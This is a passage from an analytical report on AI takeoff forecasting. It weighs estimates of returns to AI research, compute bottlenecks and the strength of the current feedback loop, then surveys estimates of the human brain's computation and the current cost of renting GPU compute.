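The figure of 1.1 comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help much more at large scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, leaving a factor of only 2.6 from changes that would have helped equally at any scale.

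This matters because the runaway model holds hardware fixed. If most good ideas work only when training runs keep growing, then millions of AI researchers on the same chips would soon have little left to find. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found ideas that work at large scale because companies wanted them while training runs were growing. With no new chips, researchers might look for different ideas and find them. Historical data can't show which explanation is right, because hardware never stopped growing.

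Most of the estimates also measure how efficiently a company can train a model, but the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently it can run one. Tadepalli therefore gives most weight to the 3.2-fold figure, which is about running models. However, it comes from a small set of freely downloadable models over about a year and a half.

The speed-up at Anthropic suggests that the older figures are out of date. Suppose training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, and that test scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of their product. With compute growth unchanged, progress 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast would require software to improve roughly 8- to 31-fold a year. That doesn't mean r has risen, because research input has also grown much faster. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding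 grew a hundredfold in six months.

### Whether experiments would hold research back

An AI company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would still have the same chips to test their ideas on. How much this would hold them back depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing per researcher. Labour and computing power are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements, like drivers and lorries, if it is below 1.

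The table shows how much total research effort grows when a company adds labour but no computing power, if both matter equally at the start.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 100 | 2,550 |

When σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour only doubles research effort. The middle column shows Cotra's simple model, in which effort rises with the square root of labour.

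*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives how the conditions for a runaway on fixed chips depend on σ. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the inputs matter equally, r has to exceed 2, which is more than any central estimate above. If σ is below 1, a runaway is impossible unless new ideas get easier to find as the field advances, in which case human researchers could have produced one without AI.

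They then tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, so labour could easily replace computing power.

But a bigger frontier model may need bigger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu instead measured computing power by how many experiments near the size of the newest models it could run, their estimate was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, since they would make the experiments and the frontier models more powerful in the same proportion.

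The data are too weak to choose between these answers. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over time, and nobody knows whether it did. The assumption is especially damaging to the second estimate, because it holds constant the number of frontier-sized experiments, whose effect Whitfill and Wu wanted to measure.

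The truth is probably between the two versions, because small experiments predict some of what happens at full size. If researchers could learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many. GovAI notes that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might become better at this than people. METR saw no sign of such a bottleneck at Anthropic, but its reasons for concluding this are redacted.

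### Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 model covers the period before full automation and lets hardware grow. In the model, AI can do more tasks as the effective compute of the largest training run increases, where effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. More capable AI then speeds up research on both software and chips and attracts more investment, all of which increases effective compute further. In his central result, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.

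The most important input is how much more effective compute the last 80% of tasks require. Davidson's best guess was ten thousand times as much. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year. At that rate, a ten-thousandfold increase takes about three and a half years even without any acceleration, so the size of this gap explains most of the three years. A hundredfold gap would close in less than two years at the same rate.

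Nobody has measured the gap, and METR's assessment provides little information about it. At double the pace, crossing a ten-thousandfold gap would take a little under two years, which is still slower than a fast takeoff.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep speeding up with no growth in chips or staff. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it is close to what an intelligence explosion means here. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

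returns to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

They set the returns to research at 1, since efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that doubling effective compute raises capability by about 4.5 points on the ECI. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort, so each point has to increase research effort by about 15%.

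Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If AI had no effect on engineers' productivity at the start of that period and had quadrupled it by the end, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to run away, though it seems to be getting stronger. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably further below the threshold.

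The conclusion depends most on how much extra research a more capable model brings, and the researchers have almost no direct evidence on this. It also depends on the efficiency estimate. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the highest figure in their review, the returns to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point. The loop would then already be strong enough to run away. Two of the researchers wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is "very loose" and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

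Naam is more sceptical. In a September 2026 essay, he calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His case rests mainly on diminishing returns. He expects AI to do research on its own eventually, but thinks a runaway would require accelerating returns, which would take a major conceptual breakthrough.

Naam also points out that AI is still unreliable at real research. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. At that rate, an agent would get through ten such tasks in a row only 22% of the time. This is good evidence that AI research is far from fully automated, but little evidence of how strong the loop would be if it were.

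METR's measurements allow a rough test of both calculations. Suppose each unit of progress leads AI to add another 0.2 units, which lead to another 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25. A loop of strength s (0.2 in this example) eventually makes progress 1 / (1 − s) times as fast as it would be without feedback, and at s = 1 there is no limit. The middle row below uses the previous section's range for how much AI alone has sped up Anthropic's progress, 1.3 to 1.7 times.

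| Basis | Strength of the loop | Resulting speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Naam, if the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak | 0.1–0.2 | 1.1–1.25 |
| METR's measurements at Anthropic | 0.23–0.41 | 1.3–1.7 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, with a fourfold gain in productivity | 0.56 | 2.3 |

By these figures, Naam underestimates the strength of the loop, though only slightly if the lower estimate of the acceleration is right. Cunningham and colleagues overestimate it, which fits their suspicion about the fourfold gain. The measured loop would still have to become about 2.4 to 4.3 times as strong to run away.

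The test assumes that the loop has had time to settle. The loop is weaker than the table suggests if part of the speed-up was a one-off gain from adopting coding agents, and stronger if the newest models have yet to have their full effect. More importantly, the loop's strength changes over time. A year earlier, AI did much less of Anthropic's research, so neither sceptical calculation is a reliable guide to 2028.

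How quickly AI adds to research effort is worth watching. If AI improves by 15 ECI points a year, it would have to double research effort about every three and a half months to meet the 15% threshold. The productivity estimates in Anthropic's Slack polls doubled within a few months, but they describe people's own tasks rather than the company's total research effort.

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, which happen when AI improves only some of the algorithms that developers need. For example, if two processes each use half of the computing power and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient. Further progress then depends on the process that AI can't improve. The acceleration could also be limited to work that is easy to check, so that AI gets much better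 at optimising AI but not at most other jobs.

### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's model includes tasks that AI can't do, so it doesn't assume full automation. It distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little computing power for its share of the work, but the tasks left to people still slow progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. A runaway therefore requires both to improve fast enough, and the slower one limits the overall speed.

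The returns on efficiency are the 1.07 in the earlier table. To estimate the returns on capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and takes the spread of task lengths from METR's own tests. On those assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The formula is:

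capability returns = k × s × g / ((1 − σ) × n)

- k = 1.31 describes how quickly long tasks thin out
- s = 0.46 is the share of horizon growth that comes from software
- g = 1.93 is the yearly growth of the horizon
- σ = 0.61 is how easily one research task can replace another
- n = 0.86 is the yearly growth of research staff

Both growth rates are continuous, so 0.69 would be one doubling a year. The result is about 3.45, well above the threshold of 1.

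Tadepalli then drew random values for all the inputs from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since it only reflects the spread of the published estimates. The result depends strongly on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to a runaway, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

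The finding that capability is unlikely to be the bottleneck is less secure than it looks. METR chose its 96 tasks to test AI, so their lengths may not match those of AI researchers' tasks. Time horizons may also grow more slowly on real work. In the rough fit to OpenAI's data earlier in this report, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold from March to October and the 80% horizon only 1.3-fold. Putting those rates into the formula gives capability returns of 2.9 and 0.8. So if a runaway requires AI that works reliably without supervision, capability could be the bottleneck, though the 80% figures are unreliable.

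The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, which makes a runaway look easier. On the other hand, it treats an AI with better judgement than any person the same as a cheaper AI with ordinary judgement. Ord similarly objects that any model in which AI only becomes cheaper to run describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. Because developers can also make AI smarter, he thinks such models may give something like a lower limit on what could happen.

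### How long each round takes

In the equations so far, every improvement feeds back into research at once. In reality, somebody has to design, train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. He shows that capability can become infinite at a finite date only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a limited period. If each round takes at least some fixed time, however short, this can't happen, no matter how much each model improves on the last.

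Large training runs can take three months or more, according to GovAI. That would begin to matter around the fifth doubling in the r = 2 column of the first table, because that doubling takes three months. Developers can shorten each round of improvement by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows by how much. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training within about three months of one another, but they may have been in training at the same time, in which case they couldn't have done much to improve each other.

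A fast takeoff is possible even if each round of AI improvement takes a minimum amount of time. If AI starts with a capability of 1 and each three-month round adds the square of its current level, capability rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 within a year. Many kinds of growth, including this one, are faster than exponential but never become infinite, and Ord considers them the normal case when rounds take time.

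## How much computation a human brain performs

Nobody can measure how much computing power an AI needs to work as a researcher until someone builds an AI that can do all of a person's cognitive work. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to match a human brain.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to estimate how much computation the brain performs. Its central figure is 10^15 FLOP/s, but the four methods it uses give answers from 10^12 to more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Joseph Carlsmith, who has a background in philosophy and was then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and warns that they may lean towards low estimates. He also explains the methods in a shorter article, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

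### Enough computing power, not an equivalent

Carlsmith compares the problem to building a brick bridge when only one bridge exists. If that bridge is made of brick, the builder can count the bricks and learn that, say, 100,000 are enough, but not the smallest number that would work. If it is made of steel, she can still try to estimate how many bricks would do the same job, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel is "equivalent" to.

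The brain doesn't do arithmetic on numbers stored in a computer's format, so Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a brain can perform, given the right software. "Equivalent" could instead mean, for example, the minimum FLOP/s needed to do the tasks, the number needed to do them in a brain-like way, or the number needed by a system that engineers could realistically create. These could differ by orders of magnitude.

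It is also easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than to show that it is necessary. A simulation of every molecule in a brain would presumably be enough, but it would take an enormous amount of computing, and an AI might need far less.

### Counting the signals between neurons

Carlsmith gives most weight to an estimate based on the brain's cells. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a fibre to its connections with other neurons, called synapses. When a spike reaches a synapse, it makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate gives the number of signals per second, and multiplying that by the FLOP needed to represent each signal gives the brain's computing speed in FLOP per second.

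| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes a second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP for each signal | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^17 |

The low and high columns are Carlsmith's. The middle column takes the geometric midpoint of each range, and its total matches his central figure.

Many older estimates used firing rates of 10 or even 100 spikes a second. Neurons can fire that fast, but the whole brain can't sustain those rates because spikes use too much energy. Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings also tend to overstate the average rate because they pick up the most active cells and miss neurons that rarely fire. The low firing rate is one of the better-supported parts of the estimate.

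The number of FLOP for each signal is much less certain. In the simplest model, a spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. Real synapses are more complicated, since their effect rises and fades over time and they sometimes fail to pass on a signal. One researcher budgets 40 FLOP for the rise and fall alone, and Carlsmith's high figure of 100 leaves some room for other complications. The additions don't need to be precise. Measurements suggest a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would do.

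A computer would also have to work out whether each receiving neuron fires, and may have to do so a thousand times a second. The average synapse receives at most about one signal a second, so working out when neurons fire may take a significant share of the computation, even though the brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. The table shows how much computation this takes for about 10^11 neurons.

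| Model of a neuron | FLOP per millisecond | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit, as in artificial neural networks | 0.1 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, two equations | 13 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, electrical currents through the cell's membrane | 1,200 | 10^17 |
| Deep network fitted to one cortical neuron | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^21 |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary. Simple models have done well in some tests. For example, a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in the output of a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex. However, that test compared one model with another, and many other tests used neurons in a dish, which may behave differently from neurons in a living brain.

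A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and related animals gives a different kind of evidence, because biologists know its function, which is to produce rhythms that control muscles. Very different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties produce nearly the same rhythms, so a machine wouldn't need to copy those details exactly to do the circuit's job. Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, pointed out that some biological detail helps it switch smoothly between rhythms, which most models can't do.

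Carlsmith expects the range from 10^13 to 10^17 to also cover learning and the brain's other ways of signalling, including hormones, electric fields and cells that aren't neurons. The changes that learning makes in the brain happen more slowly than spikes, and most of the other signals are slower, less precise or less common than spikes. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has shown that a model without these processes could do everything a brain does.

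The range may also be too high. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. Evolution was also limited to living cells and couldn't redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith finds these arguments stronger than the ones for a higher range.

### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

Another approach starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, takes the computing power the computer needs for that job, and scales it up to the whole brain. This avoids the question of which biological details matter.

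The classic estimate of the brain's computation scales up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated in 1988 that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes 10^9 calculations a second. The brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times as large as the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses weight, number of neurons, number of synapses or energy use. That gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain, and Moravec settled on 10^14.

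But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different levels of light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence for a high estimate, because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large.

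Comparing the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see, with an image-recognition network gives a lower estimate. A network called EfficientNet-B2 can sort a photograph into one of 1,000 categories with about 10^9 FLOP. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The estimate for the whole brain then depends on how much more computing the network would need to be as good as a person, and what share of the brain does this kind of work.

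| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing to match people | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Share of the brain doing the task | 0.1–1% | 0.01–0.1% | 0.003–0.03% |
| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 10^13–10^14 | 10^15–10^16 | 3 × 10^16–3 × 10^17 |

The totals agree well with the count of signals, but this means little because Carlsmith calls his values for both of these numbers "very made-up". The visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, so nobody knows what share of it to assign to recognising images. The calculation is more useful as a check on much higher estimates. An estimate far above 10^17 requires assuming that the network does less than a thousandth of the work of a small region of the brain.

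### The limit set by energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits what any ordinary computer could do with so little power. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least this much energy:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. The calculation for a brain is short:

- At a body temperature of 310 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules.
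- A power of 20 watts is 20 joules a second.
- So the brain can erase at most 20 / (3 × 10^−21), or about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

An ordinary FLOP erases at least one bit, so a perfectly efficient conventional computer running on the brain's power could perform at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The limit falls to about 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erases eight bits, and to about 10^19 FLOP/s if the computer uses the multiplier circuits in today's chips.

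This isn't a strict upper limit on the computation needed to match a brain. In theory, a machine can do very complicated calculations while erasing hardly any bits, and the brain might do something similar. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert thinks researchers are "basically clueless about how the brain's computation works".

Still, the brain probably operates far below the limit. Carlsmith cites an estimate that neurons and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the theoretical minimum energy for each bit they handle. If that is true of the whole brain, it handles very roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits a second. Bits and FLOP are different units, but this makes requirements near 10^21 FLOP/s look unlikely.

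### Communication inside the brain

Computers have to move information as well as do arithmetic, and the brain's communication is easier to measure than its computation. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a test in which a computer explores a huge random network. The score is the number of connections the computer follows each second (traversed edges per second, or TEPS).

A spike crossing a synapse can be counted as following one connection in a network. Multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second gives between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 connections a second for the brain. The computers that AI Impacts examined could perform nearly 600 FLOP for each connection they followed. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform between about 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

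AI Impacts's conversion to FLOP/s uses the same count of signals as Carlsmith's main method, so its measure is a less independent check on other estimates than AI Impacts suggests. The conversion assigns nearly 600 FLOP to each signal, while Carlsmith assigns 1 to 100. The figure of 600 comes from supercomputers, and one of the people behind the test promoted the test because supercomputers had become much better at arithmetic than at moving data. There is no reason to expect the same imbalance in a brain, so the conversion probably overestimates the brain's FLOP/s.

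Paul Christiano reached a much lower figure by comparing communication in the brain with communication in a V100, an Nvidia chip released in 2017. He thought the chip's communication was at least as good, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less for the brain. Carlsmith didn't check either estimate in detail. Since they differ by a factor of at least 100, estimates based on communication don't narrow the range much.

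### Why published estimates differ so much

Carlsmith combines the four methods and concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. He sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s would be needed. These are his personal judgements, and neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

The next table compares his figures with others that he and AI Impacts (2015) collected. These come from Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and the engineer Eric Drexler. Some of the estimates are in calculations rather than FLOP, so the comparison is approximate.

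| Estimate | Method | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled up | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 connections, 200 calculations a second each | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Models of hearing and the cerebellum, scaled up | 10^14–10^15 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation of spiking neurons | 10^18 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation at an intermediate level of detail | 10^22 |
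| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation that includes the cells' chemistry | 10^25 |
| AI Impacts, 2015 | Connections followed each second | 10^16–3 × 10^17 |
| Drexler, 2019 | AI systems compared with brain regions that do similar work | under 10^15 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signals between neurons | 10^13–10^17 |

The highest figures are for emulating a brain, which requires reproducing its internal workings, whereas an AI only has to perform the same tasks. Sandberg and Bostrom's three figures are for the levels of detail that participants at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation thought most plausible, and they may not have been typical of neuroscientists.

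Emulations can also use more computing power than they need to because they recalculate everything at fixed intervals, even where nothing is happening. Updating 10^15 synapses every millisecond takes 10^18 updates a second, although at most about a thousandth of those synapses receive a signal in any given millisecond. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that calculating effects only when a signal arrives could reduce the computing power by a couple of orders of magnitude. The saving is smaller when many neurons fire at once, and some detailed models of neurons are hard to run this way.

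The agreement among the lower estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many older estimates between 10^12 and 10^17 use the same method. They multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate, and differ mainly in the values they use for each. Carlsmith points out that if this method is wrong, all of these estimates are wrong.

### Whether a single neuron does more than this

The best evidence for a much higher number comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London, whose 2021 paper forms a chapter of *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023). They fed random signals to a detailed computer model of a neuron from the cortex and trained artificial networks to predict its output to the millisecond. They needed a deep network of five to eight layers.

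Carlsmith worked out what one of these networks, with seven layers, would cost:

- The first layer takes in 1,278 synapses over 35 time-steps and passes them to 128 units, which takes 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million multiplications.
- The other six layers take 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or 3.4 million.
- That is roughly 10 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, for every millisecond of the neuron's activity.
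- At 1,000 milliseconds a second, one neuron needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s.
- With 10^11 neurons, the brain needs about 2 × 10^21.

This is two million times Carlsmith's central estimate. The complexity came mainly from NMDA receptors, proteins at synapses whose effect depends on what else is happening nearby in the cell. When the researchers removed this dependence from their model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to match it.

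But predicting what a system will do can take far more computation than the system itself usefully performs. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work. The researchers also expected that a smaller network might work, and the brain may not depend on every spike arriving at exactly the right millisecond. Multiplying by 10^11 also treats every neuron as a large cortical cell, although most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs each.

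The shape of a neuron suggests a lower estimate of the computation required. Its inputs arrive on dendrites, branches that can do some processing before the signal reaches the cell body. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and calculating how strongly to respond takes 10 FLOP each time. One update then takes 1,010 FLOP without any processing in the branches, or 1,120 if ten branches each process 100 inputs first. A branching tree can't have more of these processing points than it has inputs, so processing in the branches can increase the total at most about elevenfold.

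This argument is weaker for Carlsmith's estimate, because he counts FLOP only when a spike arrives. If a computer had to update 100 branches in every neuron each millisecond, at 10 FLOP per update, matching the brain would take 10^11 neurons × 100 branches × 10 FLOP × 1,000 updates per second = 10^17 FLOP/s. That is 100 times his central estimate but still within his range.

Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed a good test, teaching a real cortical neuron a task that normally takes a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would make the high estimate much more believable, but Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it. Until somebody succeeds, the study is a reason to treat numbers around 10^21 as a serious possibility, but not as the most likely answer.

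### Memory and software

A computer fast enough to match a brain may still have too little memory to store one. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the brain's memory at about 10^15 bytes. The American supercomputer El Capitan performs 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and has about 5.4 × 10^15 bytes of fast memory, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. It is fast enough to run about 1,700 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, but its memory would hold only five. If the brain has 10^14 synapses and each stores only 4.7 bits, the memory would hold about 90.

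The gap between how fast chips can calculate and how fast they can move data has been growing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the peak speed of hardware has roughly tripled every two years. In the same time, the rate at which chips can read from memory has grown only 1.6-fold, and the rate at which they can send data to one another 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, those rates compound to gains of about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. For simulations of mammal brains, memory and the links between chips are already bigger obstacles than arithmetic.

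Memory is less of an obstacle to running many copies of the same AI, because they can share one set of stored connections. In a comment under the LessWrong post *brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*, its author argues that about 1,000 graphics chips could run about 1,000 copies of a single brain-sized network. No single chip would have to store the whole network. Running even one copy therefore takes a lot of memory, but memory adds much less to the cost of running many. The saving is smaller if each copy has to store different things it has learned.

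A more basic objection is that hardware isn't enough without the right software, even for much smaller brains. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Some models now reproduce particular behaviours of the worm, but as of 2020, none behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations, and computing power wasn't the main obstacle.

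Carlsmith accepts this objection, but notes that machine learning makes it less decisive. Training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write by hand. Enough hardware can therefore help solve the software problem, though training a system takes far more computation than running it. For one image-recognition network, training took about a billion times as much computation as classifying a single picture.

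### Recent estimates and the range to use

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 do not converge on a new figure. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10^16 with a hundredfold spread and calls the brain-equivalent a deliberately rough yardstick.

*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, also starts from 10^15 FLOP/s. It raises the figure to 10^24 FLOP a year, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, because the brain is so efficient that an AI might need more computation to do the hardest tasks. That could well be true of early systems, but the size of the increase is a guess, and *GATE* allows for an error of a factor of 100 in either direction.

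*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), a preprint that models the brain as a computing device, gives the highest of these recent figures. It gives a range of 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s and another figure of 6.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. These describe the computing power of the modelled brain, which may be much greater than its tasks require. They are also for double-precision arithmetic, which is far more precise than synapses seem to be.

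Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements for brain emulation "radically uncertain" and still cite a 2008 range of 10^15 to 10^30. Nobody yet knows how much biological detail an accurate emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest studying this in worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers can map the connections, record the activity of many neurons and check which details improve a simulation. Scientists have already mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains, so such evidence may arrive long before anyone can emulate a human brain.

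The calculations in the following sections use 10^15 FLOP/s as the central value, with 10^13 and 10^17 as the low and high cases. The central value is Carlsmith's best guess, and the other two are the ends of the range from his most detailed method. The range also includes most of the estimates based on visual processing and the central values of *GATE* and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*. It leaves out Sandberg and Bostrom's figures because an AI doesn't have to copy a brain's internal workings. It also leaves out the figure of 2 × 10^21 because that figure assumes that predicting a neuron's behavior takes no more computation than doing the neuron's job.

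One H100-equivalent could match a hundred brains in the low case and one brain in the central case. In the high case, matching one brain would take a hundred H100-equivalents. If hardware speed keeps tripling every two years, a hundredfold error in the estimate changes when a given machine matches a brain by about eight years. If matching a brain took 10^21 FLOP/s, the date would be about 25 years later than in the central case.

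## What a brain-equivalent of computing costs

At the end of November 2026, an H100 cost about $2.95 an hour to rent, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Since an H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, that is also the hourly price of a brain-equivalent in the central case. The price would be about three cents an hour in the low case and $295 in the high case. The real price could easily be several times higher or lower, depending on how one measures the chip's speed and what one counts as its cost.

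### Measuring price-performance

Price-performance is a chip's speed divided by its price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks it for the graphics chips (GPUs) used to train major AI models, using FLOP/s for speed and the inflation-adjusted purchase price. It counts operations on 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven significant digits, to make old and new chips comparable.

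AI rarely needs 32-bit precision, and chips are much faster without it. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. At the 32-bit speed, a brain-equivalent would take 15 H100s and cost $44 an hour. With 8-bit numbers, which Carlsmith guesses would be precise enough, the chip is twice as fast as at 16 bits and the cost falls to about $1.50 an hour.

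Rent also differs greatly from the cost of owning a chip. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), from a company that rents out chips, puts the purchase price of an H100 at $25,000 to $35,000 and the rent at $2.20 to $12.29 an hour, depending on the provider. A $30,000 chip that runs constantly for four years costs 86 cents an hour. The rent also has to cover the server, building, electricity, staff, idle time and profit. Even so, a chip rented out constantly at $2.95 an hour brings in its purchase price in 14 months.

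Even one type of chip has no single market rent. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, 29% more than customers were paying according to an index of transactions. S&P Global Energy, which has begun publishing daily rents, says rents also vary with the type of service and contract.

Chips also run below their rated speed. Meta reported that its H100s ran at 38% to 43% of rated speed when it trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. At 40%, performing 10^15 operations a second would cost about $7.40 an hour.

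Customers also pay a lot for memory. The H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and in late November it rented for $6.88 an hour, 2.3 times the H100's price. A brain-sized AI that needed the extra memory would therefore cost more than an estimate based on the H100's rent.

### Purchase prices to the end of 2025

For most of the history of computing, a dollar has bought more computation each year, but the rate of improvement has varied a lot. AI Impacts found that computing power per dollar grew about tenfold every four years over the 25 years to the mid-2010s, but only every 10 to 16 years towards the end of that period. Epoch's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) found that price-performance doubled every 2.5 years across 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. The electronics site ALLPCB gives the same rate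 for general graphics chips and a doubling every 2.1 years for those used in machine learning.

| Hardware | Improvement a year |
|---|---|
| Computers in general, quarter-century to the mid-2010s | 78% |
| Computers in general, last years of that period | 15–26% |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2021 | 32% |
| AI chips bought, 2023–2025 | 49% |

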